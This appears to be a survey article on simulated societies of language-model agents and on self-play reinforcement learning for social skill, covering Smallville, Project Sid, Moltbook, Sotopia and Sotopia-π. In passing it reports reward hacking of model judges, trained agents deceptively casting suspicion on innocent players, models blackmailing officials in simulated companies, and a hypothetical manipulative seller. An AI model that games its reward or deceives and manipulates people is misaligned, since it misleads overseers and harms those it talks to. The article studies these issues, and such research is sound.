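# Language-model agent societies and self-play for social skill: understanding, cooperative values or persuasion

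## Simulated social interaction as a test and as training for language models

In simulated social interaction, researchers place several language models, or several copies of one model, in a shared situation and assign them roles in which they talk, bargain or play a game. Since 2023 the settings have ranged from small virtual towns to two-person haggling over a used car. Researchers first built these settings to test social ability, then began to train models in them by reinforcing behaviour that leads to a good outcome in a conversation or a win in a game. They disagree about whether this training teaches a model to understand other people better, to adopt cooperative values, or mainly to influence others more effectively.

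Most of the training experiments use small models with publicly available weights, and their conversation partners are nearly always other models. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained models of 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters, and no human took part in any of their games. Such results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems or to conversation with people.

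### Agents, personas and episodes

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. To turn it into an agent, a programmer wraps it in ordinary code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. The harness builds the prompt, reads the model's answer, carries out any action it names, and puts the result into the next prompt. A language-model agent is a model run in this loop, where it observes a situation, chooses what to say or do, and sees the result. In a social simulation, the prompt also contains a persona, a character for the agent to play, with a biography, traits and often a secret.

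*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a format for simulated conversations between agents that many later experiments borrow. In one scenario, both agents read that somebody is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The buyer also has a private goal of getting the chair for $80, and the seller has a private goal of selling it for $90. Each agent sees its own persona. Friends also see everything in each other's personas except secrets, while strangers see nothing of each other's. The agents take turns to speak, make a gesture, perform a physical action, do nothing or leave, all in text. The conversation stops when one of them leaves or after 20 turns, a limit the researchers chose because people usually finish such tasks within it.

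An episode is one complete run of this kind, from the opening situation to the final score. The score usually comes from a model judge, a language model that rates the conversation against a written rubric. Sotopia's best-known rating is the goal completion score, which runs from 0 to 10 and measures how fully an agent achieved its private goal.

### Towns, role-play and games

Simulated towns have the loosest structure. Most follow the design of *Generative Agents* (2023), in which software stores what each inhabitant has observed and retrieves the memories relevant to the present moment, and the language model turns these into reflections and plans. Later simulations had far more agents. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes Project Sid, which ran 500 agents in the video game Minecraft. These towns have no winner, and researchers watch for what develops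 in them, such as specialised roles or changes to collective rules.

Goal-directed role-play is shorter and more focused. Two agents play out a scene, each with a goal, and a judge rates how it went. The scenes can be as ordinary as sharing a blanket with a friend or asking a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call. The right approach depends on the other agent's character. An appeal to good manners may work on someone who values conformity, and an appeal to feelings may work on someone caring.

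Games of negotiation or hidden roles have rules that determine who did well. In Werewolf, two or more players secretly belong to the werewolf side, which kills a player each night, and by day everyone talks and votes on whom to eliminate. The villagers have to find the werewolves by reasoning about what people say, and the werewolves have to talk their way out of suspicion. Small choices about the format also matter a good deal. In experiments by Huang and Xiao (2026), summarised in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, agents played the related game Mafia in groups of 8 to 46. When all players broadcast their statements simultaneously, groups identified the hidden adversaries better than silent groups did in all nine compositions tested, but most of that advantage disappeared when players spoke in turn. A score from such a game therefore depends on the speaking order as well as the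 model, and comparisons between games need to account for both.

### Why researchers turned to interaction

Older tests of social ability are sets of questions. The classic test of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, tells a child about a boy called Maxi who leaves the kitchen before his mother moves the chocolate to another cupboard. The child then has to say where Maxi will look for it. A correct answer from a language model proves little, since the story and its solution are widely available online. It also doesn't show how the model would use that knowledge. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Akata and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4, now an old model, played a repeated game where two players want to meet but prefer different concerts. People tend to settle into taking turns. GPT-4 could predict this pattern when asked but kept choosing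 its own favourite, a failure that a set of questions would not have revealed.

The precursor of the present work was Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then move simultaneously. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues combined a dialogue model with a planning engine. Over 40 online games, Cicero scored more than double the human average. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, and concluded that it won through strategy and remained limited at deception and persuasion.

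Meta's team could draw on 12.9 million messages from some 40,000 games on a single website. Few human activities leave a record like that, and fewer still leave one that shows what each speaker wanted and whether they got it. The Go program AlphaGo and its successors improved by playing against themselves, which suggested a way around this shortage. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, name this self-play as the inspiration for having a language model converse with itself.

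The analogy has a known weakness, which is that Go is a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that in finite games of this type, certain self-play algorithms converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee doesn't hold when success depends on cooperating with people. Two copies of a program can settle on conventions that nobody else understands, and in earlier experiments, agents that had to communicate solved their tasks in a language no human could read. A model first trained on human text is presumably less prone to this, but nothing rules it out.

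### How the training works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by making behaviour more likely when it is followed by higher reward. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it with a thermostat that observes the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater at random, but over many rounds it learns to turn it on when the room is cold. The rule that maps a situation to an action is called the policy. In the experiments discussed here, the policy is the language model being trained, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the next utterance.

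Training often begins with behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to imitate, word by word, recorded conversations of a stronger model or of people. This teaches form and manners quickly, but it doesn't let the model try something else and see what happens, as reinforcement learning does.

Two algorithms recur in this literature, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward from each point, and reinforces actions that lead to better results than the estimate. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, saves computation by replacing the critic with a comparison between several runs from the same starting situation.

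He and colleagues, for example, play every starting position of a game eight times. Each run receives the credit

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the average of the eight rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and suppose the model wins two games of the eight. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each win gets a credit of about +1.7 and each loss about −0.6. Every turn in a game shares that game's credit, so a foolish remark in a winning game earns as much as the remark that won it.

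In self-play, copies of the same model play all sides. Jiang and colleagues have one model speak for every participant in a conversation and update it on all of their turns together. They chose PPO rather than GRPO because the participants determine one another's results. The runs in a GRPO group are supposed to be independent attempts at one task, but a buyer and a seller in the same conversation have different tasks and influence each other.

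The reward can come from a model judge or from the rules of a game. According to He and colleagues, judges are expensive, noisy and open to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure. For example, if a judge gives high scores to warm phrases, the model will learn to produce more of them. Game rules are harder to exploit in this way, but they do not remove the problem. In self-played Werewolf, one team always wins, however badly both have played, and Jiang and colleagues found that poor turns were rewarded as a result. They had to add a model judge to filter out unnatural or degenerate utterances, and to stop training early when the filter began to reject too many.

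### Payoffs

The incentives in an episode can be written as a table of payoffs. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with A's points first and B's second:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, but if both defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. A game where each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate is a social dilemma. Social dilemmas are a type of mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a zero-sum game, the two numbers in every cell would add up to zero, and the players would have no reason to cooperate.

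Scenarios labelled competitive often also require cooperation. Werewolf is zero-sum between the teams, but members of a team win or lose together and have to coordinate. Jiang and colleagues describe Sotopia's bargaining scenes as ones where one participant's gain is necessarily the other's loss. This is true of the price but not of the sale itself, because if the buyer and seller of the chair can't agree, neither gets what they wanted. Haggling is therefore a mixed-motive game, and training a model on it can reward compromise as well as toughness.

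### Three things that training might produce

Social understanding here means inference about other people's minds and norms that still works with new partners and new tasks. A higher score against the training partner is therefore weak evidence of it, and testing with a different partner is better. He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on hidden-role games against one fixed opponent and then tested it against another. When the model played the majority, which has to find the hidden players, reinforcement learning raised its win rate against the new opponent from 41% to 57%. When it played the hidden role, training raised its win rate against the familiar opponent from 52% to 74% but left it at 37.5% against the new one. The model seems to have learned a general skill for finding hidden players, but what it learned about hiding worked only against the opponent it trained with.

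Prosocial values are a disposition to give weight to others' interests even when doing so lowers one's own reward. Evidence that training instilled them would have to come from choices where helping lowers the model's reward and brings no later benefit, and it would have to show a change from the same model before training. The comparison matters because some models already cooperate readily. In experiments by Fontana and colleagues (2025), cited by van Duijn and colleagues, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Good answers to moral questions are weak evidence, since models that give them have gone on to blackmail officials in simulated companies. Even help that lowers the helper's reward can be ambiguous. Rats will free a trapped cage mate when doing so means giving up some chocolate, and biologists still disagree about whether they do it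 out of empathy or to relieve their own distress.

Persuasive skill is the ability to change what others believe or do, whether or not the change serves them. To measure it, researchers need to know the partner's belief or choice before and after the conversation, and they need cases where the agent argues for something false or harmful as well as cases where it is right. Counting manipulative remarks shows only what the agent attempts. In a study by He and colleagues, hidden players cast suspicion on somebody they knew to be innocent in 34% of their speeches after reinforcement learning, up from 22% before, while they told outright falsehoods less often. These counts don't measure whether the accusations changed any votes.

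These outcomes can look identical in a successful episode. Suppose an agent is selling a used car and the buyer keeps hesitating. The seller asks what is bothering her, learns that her last car needed a very expensive repair, and suggests that she choose a mechanic to inspect this one. The car passes the inspection and she buys it at a fair price. A model judge would score both highly, and training would make everything the seller did more likely.

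The seller may have inferred from the buyer's manner that she was worried about repairs, not money. If so, it should do as well with a buyer who hesitates for a different reason, or in a quarrel between flatmates where nothing is for sale. It may have given weight to her interests, in which case it should tell her about a failing gearbox mentioned in its private instructions, even though that loses the sale. Or it may have learned that a sympathetic question followed by reassurance closes deals. It would then discover her fear of repairs just as well when the gearbox is failing, and use it to talk her out of the inspection. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, since honest and dishonest sellers both benefit from knowing why a buyer hesitates. The episodes with the new buyer and the failing gearbox can distinguish between the explanations, which the transcript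 of the first sale can't do alone.

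## Generative-agent towns and what their social behaviour shows

The simulated towns came before most of the training experiments, and they show how language-model agents behave socially when nobody has trained them to. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 agents in Smallville, a village with a cafe, a bar, a college and a few shops, drawn in the style of the game The Sims. Each agent started with a one-paragraph persona. John Lin, for instance, runs the pharmacy, loves his family, and knows of some neighbours he has never met. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, generated everything the agents said and decided.

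### How a generative agent works

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and two days of village life soon exceed it. The software therefore keeps a memory stream for each agent, a list of everything the agent has observed. An entry is a plain sentence, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries", with the time of its creation and the time the software last retrieved it. Before the agent acts or speaks, the software scores the entries and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

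$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the entry was last retrieved. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each entry when it is created. It rated cleaning up a room 2 and asking one's crush out on a date 8. For relevance, the software converts the entry and the current situation into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar their directions are. It then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The formula allows different weights for the three scores, but Park and colleagues weighted them equally.

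Suppose Maria walks into the cafe and Isabella is about to talk to her about a Valentine's Day party. Isabella has three memories. The figures are invented, and arrows show the rescaling.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing the party with Maria | 24 | 0.887 → 0.00 | 7 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Setting out the pastries | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.14 | 1.14 |
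| The refrigerator is empty | 10 | 0.951 → 0.59 | 3 → 0.20 | 0.10 → 0.00 | 0.79 |

The party discussion ranks first although it is the oldest memory, and if the prompt had room for only two entries, the refrigerator would be left out. Retrieving the party discussion also resets its recency, which makes it easier to retrieve next time. When there are few memories, the rescaling exaggerates small differences. A day's delay lowers the raw recency value by only about a tenth, but here the entry loses the whole recency point.

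Agents that rely on observations alone draw shallow conclusions. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a simulated student, whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. They addressed this by adding a process called reflection, which runs whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, about two or three times a day. The software gives the model the 100 latest memory entries and prompts it for the three most salient questions that can be answered from them. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question, prompts the model to draw inferences, and stores these as new entries with pointers to the evidence. Later reflections can build on earlier ones. With reflection, Klaus's memories included the inference that he was dedicated to his research, and he chose Maria, who was also doing research.

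Planning keeps behaviour coherent over a day. The model drafts an agent's day in five to eight blocks, then divides these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, when the software just prompts the model for Klaus's next action at each moment, he eats lunch at 12, 12:30 and 1. At each time step, the software gives the model what the agent has just perceived, and the model determines whether the agent should react. If so, it rewrites the rest of the plan. In a conversation, the model writes each speaker's lines from that speaker's own memories, whereas one model scripting all the characters together would have access to everybody's secrets.

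### What happened in Smallville

The researchers planted the news that Sam intended to run for mayor and that Isabella intended to hold a Valentine's Day party at the cafe. After two game days, they asked all 25 agents about both and checked every claim of knowledge against the dialogue in that agent's memory stream. Eight agents, including Sam, knew about his candidacy, and thirteen, including Isabella, knew about the party. Of the 300 possible pairs of agents, the number who knew of each other rose from about 50 to about 220.

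Five of the twelve agents who had heard about the party came. Three others said they couldn't come because of other commitments. The remaining four said they were interested but never added the party to their plans for the day.

Passing on news requires little social ability in this design. When two agents meet, one mentions something from its retrieved memories, and the software records it in the other's memory stream. Attending an event demands more of an agent, because it has to retrieve the invitation when it plans its day. Most of those invited either failed to retrieve it or had something else to do.

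To find out which parts of the architecture mattered, the team interviewed the agents at the end of the run with different parts of their memory switched off. The questions ranged from "Who is running for mayor?" to what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning. A hundred people each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of answers by believability, including one written by crowdworkers playing the agent. The rankings were converted into ratings like those used in chess, so a condition scores higher if its answers tend to be ranked above the others.

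| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. The victory over the crowdworkers is less impressive than it sounds, since Park and colleagues recruited them as a check on basic competence, not to show the best that people can do. Good recall also makes an agent more believable. An agent with no memory denied knowing an acquaintance, which anyone who had seen the replay would notice. Some questions came closer to testing an understanding of others. When asked what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday, Maria had no idea without reflection, but with it she suggested something related to mathematical music composition.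 She had inferred another agent's interests, though from many conversations in which those interests had come up.

The model's weights stayed fixed throughout the two days, and only the text in the memories and prompts changed. Any social behaviour must therefore have come from the model's earlier training, the personas, or the instructions in the software. Some of the errors show the influence of earlier training. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and eventually said she was interested in English literature. Park and colleagues suspect that this agreeableness came from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a chat model to follow requests. Someone who saw only the town could easily have mistaken the agreeableness for a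 cooperative culture that had developed there.

### Larger societies

Other researchers soon turned the design into Concordia, a reusable software library for building such simulations. According to Durupinar's *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (2026), Concordia's agents state in plain language what they intend to do, and a component called the Game Master translates this into effects on the simulated world. Smallville already had a simple form of this step, in which the language model inferred that making an espresso changes the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". A contest in cooperation later ran on Concordia, and the simulations GovSim and *The Energy Society* (2026) also address cooperation.

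*Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, placed agents in Minecraft and tried to measure their progress as a civilisation. Each agent runs about ten modules in parallel, so it can talk while it digs. But an agent could then promise someone a pickaxe through one module while another sent it off exploring. To prevent this, Altera added a central controller that makes each decision first and passes it to the modules for speech and action.

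The evidence for the project's several claims about social life varies a lot in quality. In one experiment, 30 agents with identical personalities and a shared goal settled into roles such as farmer, guard and blacksmith within 20 minutes. GPT-4o assigned these labels from the goals the agents had written for themselves, but the agents' actions offered some independent support, since farmers gathered seeds and guards built fences. When Altera removed the module that builds profiles of other agents, the roles no longer persisted. The division of labour apparently depended on information about the others, as one would expect if the agents were adjusting to one another.

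Altera also reported that 50 agents learned over four hours to judge how likeable the others were. The measurement is close to circular, because language models produced both the agents' behaviour and the likeability scores. A model estimated each agent's "true" likeability from its persona and used the same prompt to estimate its "perceived" likeability from what other agents had written about it. A strong correlation between the two may mainly show that language models agree on how a likeable character sounds.

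The tax experiment had a firmer outcome measure, the share of an agent's inventory that ended up in a community chest. Twenty-five agents lived under a law that set the tax at 20%, and they paid about that much. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxation, and halfway through the agents voted on amendments. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the vote cut the rate to between 5 and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. Pro-tax campaigners pushed payments up, and when the researchers froze the law, payments stayed the same. The researchers ran four simulations of each condition. The experiment shows that a few agents with no training in persuasion swayed the votes of many. It doesn't show how institutions arise, because Altera supplied the tax, the voting procedure and the agent that drafted the amendments.

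The best-known claim, that religion spread through a society of 500 agents, rests on a single run. Twenty agents acted as priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. Altera counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any agent that said "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. Agents could move up this scale but never down, so the number of converts could only rise. An agent that used these words to mock the priests or talk about dinner would also have counted as a convert. Altera also ran societies of more than 1,000 agents, but these overloaded the Minecraft server and left some agents unresponsive. Altera acknowledges in its report that models trained on human writing can't simulate the invention of democracy or money from scratch.

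AgentSociety was larger, simulating more than 10,000 agents and about five million interactions. Its builders used it to study political polarisation, inflammatory messages, universal basic income and the effects of hurricanes. Another version ran 30,000 agents faster than real time on 24 graphics processors. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) also describes OASIS, which supports up to a million agents and shows the spread of misinformation, group polarisation and herd effects. Durupinar credits AgentSociety with reproducing recognisable patterns of human behaviour across a population. Reproducing these patterns is a more demanding standard than believability, because human data can contradict the results. It is still a poor measure of individual social ability, because individuals with very different habits can produce the same overall pattern as a group.

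### Moltbook

In early 2026 agents began to meet in large numbers outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a public social network where every participant is an AI agent. Most join through OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. Once the owner has installed the Moltbook extension, the agent downloads instructions from the site every 30 minutes and follows them. It checks the feed and may comment or post.

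*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days of activity. The site had profiles, votes, followers and 5,400 communities, but the agents barely used them as people do. Of the agents who wrote posts, 91.4% never returned to their own threads, whereas on Reddit the original poster takes part in roughly 30 to 40% of threads. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply. Almost two thirds of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them, and the agents almost never disagreed openly. Of the agents, 97.9% never posted in a community that matched their profile.

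Reciprocity, the share of interactions that go both ways, was 3.3%, compared with 30 to 60% on Reddit. Twitter's figure is 22%, but it counts mutual followers, so it isn't quite comparable. The count of flat conversations may be somewhat too high because the site's interface made deep threads hard to collect, and the researchers recovered the full depth for only about 7,000 busy posts.

Their most informative evidence comes from changes to the instruction files, six of which they traced through archived copies. Rate limits and content filters altered behaviour at once. Advice such as upvoting good posts or staying on topic had no effect until the site made it an explicit step in the checklist. When the site redesigned the checklist in March, daily posts halved. The agents' pattern of activity followed their instructions much more closely than it followed anything they wrote to each other.

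However, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a study of the same platform by Lin and colleagues (2026), which found that more than 150,000 agents had formed communities around themes such as philosophy, finance and machine consciousness without human guidance. The two findings are compatible if the communities' themes differ in name only. In the larger dataset, 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions.

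Moltbook's results don't refute Smallville's, because according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook's agents kept no memory between sessions and had no goals of their own. Without memory, they couldn't resume an earlier conversation. The comparison suggests that much of Smallville's social life depended on what Park and colleagues had built around the model, and that a capable model given only a profile and a feed won't produce it.

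### What a plausible society proves

Li and Tao (2026) give the general form of the objection in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*. Researchers usually check whether agents stay in character and sound sensible. An agent playing a voter can do both yet reach its choice through a process nothing like a voter's. A better check is to change the incentives and see whether the agent's decisions change as a person's would. Li and Tao add that conversation is only part of what shapes a society. If a platform fights a rumour by showing it to fewer people, a simulation in which agents only exchange messages cannot represent that intervention. They want researchers to specify who sees what, in which order, and how the environment responds. The effect of speaking order in the Mafia experiments shows why such details matter.

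Li and Tao want to simulate people, which is a stricter aim than social ability, because an agent might respond intelligently to others in ways no human would. For both aims, though, it matters how a plausible transcript was produced, and two studies show how much can depend on parts of the system that the transcript doesn't reveal. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) turned Smallville into a traffic simulation and tested whether agents would break a rule when an emergency justified it, for example by crossing on red to escape a fire. They added a step that checks whether breaking the rule is necessary, proportionate and without alternative. Agents with this step handled the cases better than unmodified ones, and the failures returned when the researchers removed it. The improvement came entirely from the software around the language model. Durupinar simulated crowds in which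 alarm could spread from agent to agent, and found that the choice of language model affected whether this emotional contagion emerged at all.

A further objection concerns counting. Five hundred agents sound like much more evidence than 25, but only if each agent counts as a separate observation. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested this assumption with groups of eight identical copies of one model, Qwen3-122B. The copies had to divide a budget, and each held one of two private briefs that framed the problem differently. In some runs they talked in pairs for 30 rounds, while in others they had the same briefs and no conversation. Each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. Its drift was the sum of the absolute changes on the five traits,

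$$d = \sum_{f=1}^{5}\left|s_f^{\text{after}} - s_f^{\text{before}}\right|$$

Average drift was about 0.92 points higher with conversation than without it in one scenario and 0.91 points higher in the other, or about 0.18 points per trait. Five other models changed in the same direction. The questions were not about budgets, so the drift was more than a change of opinion about the topic discussed.

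A control condition makes the cause of the drift less clear. Copies that spent an equal number of model calls writing to themselves also drifted, by 0.69 and 0.71 points more than copies that did nothing. Copies that conversed drifted further than the solitary writers, by 0.23 points in one scenario and 0.20 in the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Much of the drift may therefore come from producing a lot of text. Solitary copies also remain independent of one another however much they drift, because they exchange no messages. The better reason to treat a whole group as one observation is that its members share a history and influence each other's answers, a reason Zheng and colleagues also give.

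The loss of information can be large. If the answers of any two agents in a run have a correlation of $\rho$, the average over $n$ agents is only as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, 500 agents are worth about 10. Even that describes a single history. The thirteen agents who knew about Isabella's party had learned of it through one chain of encounters, and Altera's converts all lived in the same simulated world. Only repeated runs could show whether the news or the religion would usually travel that far.

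Defenders of the method accept many of these problems but disagree with critics about how serious they are. The position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that results so far are limited but argues that the main obstacles can be overcome. It recommends using simulations for pilot and exploratory studies now, and more widely as models and evaluations improve. Some evidence supports this view. Yehia and colleagues cite work by Manning and Horton (2026) in which agents given instructions grounded in theory predicted human behaviour in new settings more accurately than standard behavioural and game-theoretic models did. Such predictions are far better evidence than a convincing transcript because they can turn out to be wrong.

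Durupinar points to another use, which is to study the agents for their own sake, whether or not they resemble people. This avoids the dispute about human realism but still requires repeated runs and proper controls. Neither use by itself establishes social understanding. Predicting what people do on average is different from working out what one particular partner wants, and agents have little reason to work that out in a town where nothing depends on it.

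## The view that goal-directed conversation teaches social understanding

An agent in Smallville lost nothing by misjudging a neighbour. But when an agent needs somebody else's agreement to reach a goal, a misjudgement can keep it from succeeding, and training can use that result to improve the agent. Several research groups have built on this idea, usually by analogy with people. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that humans learn social skills through imitation and social interaction, and proposes teaching language-model agents in both ways. It likens this method to inferential social learning, a psychological theory that people draw conclusions about social situations as well as copying others.

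On this view, no single script should work everywhere, because neither agent knows the other's goal and the partner's character changes from one episode to the next. Over thousands of episodes, an agent that works out what its current partner wants ought to do better than one that doesn't, and training would reinforce whatever helps it do this. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, consider reinforcement learning a natural fit because a model can find strategies in the interactions without people labelling them.

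The argument fails if one script works in nearly every conversation. For example, if a warm tone and an early offer of compromise earn a good score from almost any partner, training will reinforce them, and the agent never has to work out who it is talking to.

### Sotopia and its rubric

Most of the evidence comes from Sotopia. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 draft scenarios and characters, corrected the drafts by hand, and discarded a tenth of the scenarios. The final set has 40 characters and 90 scenarios, which are cooperative, competitive or mixed. Each character has an age, an occupation, personality traits, moral and personal values, a decision-making style and a secret.

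Two characters may be relatives, friends, romantic partners, acquaintances or strangers. Their relationship limits which scenes they can appear in (a family dinner requires relatives) and determines what they know about each other. Acquaintances, for example, see each other's name, occupation, pronouns and public information, but not personality. Each scenario is used with five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks. After each episode, a judge rates both agents on seven dimensions.

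| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it gained new and important information |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship and the agent's reputation improved or suffered |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost, now and in the longer term |
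| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away something it wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |

The overall score is the average of the seven. The last two scales have a maximum of zero because Zhou and colleagues regard keeping secrets and obeying rules as a baseline, so a perfect agent would average 40/7, or about 5.7. In their tests the models lost only about a tenth of a point on each of these two scales, so the scales had little effect on the rankings.

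No dimension directly measures whether an agent understood its partner. The knowledge dimension comes closest, but it covers new information of any kind. An agent can also reach its goal while being quite wrong about why its partner agreed. A higher score is therefore not enough on its own to show better understanding.

In 2023 people still did clearly better than the best model on difficult tasks. Zhou and colleagues selected the 20 tasks that looked hardest for GPT-4 and had people play them through a chat interface, either with GPT-4 or with each other, without knowing which. On goal completion, GPT-4 averaged 4.85 with human partners, while people averaged 5.95 with GPT-4 and 6.15 with each other. Because the tasks were chosen to be hard for GPT-4, the gap exaggerates how far behind it was in general.

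Several differences in behavior explain the gap between GPT-4 and people. With a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering $454, so haggling could only push the price above its target. People opened at $400 and often settled below $454. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people held out for their own choice. GPT-4 also repeated its partner's point before answering, and it used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people.

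In these examples, GPT-4 seems to have lacked toughness more than insight into its partner. Training that raises the goal score might teach only toughness. People averaged −0.60 on social rules in their conversations with GPT-4, slightly worse than its score of zero, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Later researchers use the name Sotopia-hard for a set of 14 scenarios, and they have changed both the judge and the partner several times. Zhou and colleagues also found that a weak partner lowers the score of whoever talks to it. A goal score therefore means little outside the experiment it comes from.

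### Imitating GPT-4, then one's own successes

Sotopia-π used training tasks that didn't appear in the test. It drew keywords from three collections of everyday social situations and norms, and had GPT-4 write a new scenario and a pair of goals around each keyword. However, it reused Sotopia's 40 characters, so the characters in the test had also appeared in training.

Next, two GPT-4 agents played through 100 of these tasks, using ten different pairs of characters for each. GPT-4 rated how far each agent had achieved its goal, and the team kept the conversations with the best ratings. Every turn in them became a training example, with everything the speaker could see at that moment as the input and what it said or did as the output. Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, learned to reproduce these turns, a method called behaviour cloning.

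In the last step, called self-reinforcement, the cloned model played both sides of further conversations. GPT-4 rated these too, and the team trained the model on its own best ones. They kept a top-rated proportion of the conversations rather than all those above a set score, because a fixed threshold worked badly when some tasks were much harder than others. This procedure trains the model only to imitate its successes and does not penalize its failures.

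For the test, the trained models talked to GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 was the judge. These are the goal completion scores on all tasks:

| Model | Goal completion |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 5.07 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 5.83 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 7.27 |
| Behaviour cloning, then self-reinforcement | 7.62 |
| GPT-4 | 7.62 |

The small model apparently matched GPT-4, the model it imitated, on the full set of scenarios. On the 14 hard scenarios it scored 5.71, close to GPT-4's 5.89, although human raters saw a much wider gap there. The tie on the full set may not be a fair comparison, because GPT-4's figure matches, to the second decimal, an average that Zhou and colleagues had published across several partner models, some of them weak. If the Sotopia-π team reused that figure, GPT-4 had a different mix of partners than the small model did.

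The table's results also fit poorly with the idea that agents learn social skill by interacting. Cloning added 2.20 points, while training on the model's own conversations added only 0.35 after cloning and 0.76 without it. Most of the gain came from imitation, and some of what the model imitated may have been very basic. In one scene that the team examined closely, the untrained model kept up a proper conversation in only 22% of episodes. In the others, it fell silent or the exchange ended after a few turns. A model that learns to keep a conversation going will raise its goal score considerably, even if it understands people no better.

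That scene was the team's safety test. One character wants to injure a third person he dislikes, and the other wants to express dislike of the same person but prevent violence. Each model played each role nine times. As the would-be attacker, the untrained model stated an intention to injure the person every time, while the fully trained model did so in 44% of episodes, the same rate as GPT-4. The average number of toxic words fell from 3.6 before training to 0.9 after it. As the peacemaker, the fully trained model talked its partner out of the plan every time, compared with 11% of the time for the untrained model. It suggested an average of 2.9 alternatives, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4.

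The team was surprised that a model trained only to complete social goals had become safer. The result fits their view, since an agent playing the attacker would have scored higher by pursuing the attack. But it comes from a single scene, and the 44% is four of nine episodes. Safety also didn't improve steadily across the stages of training. The model that had only gone through cloning still proceeded every time and used 7.5 toxic words on average, about twice as many as before training, perhaps partly because it talked more. The peacemaker's success could reflect either safety or persuasiveness. The team describes the trained model as having gained both, and in this scene persuasion served a good end because the assigned goal was good.

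The team also checked whether the training had damaged the model's general knowledge, as further training often does. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, its score fell from 49.21 to 48.57, which was not a statistically significant change. The team suggests that social ability may be largely independent of the ability to answer questions.

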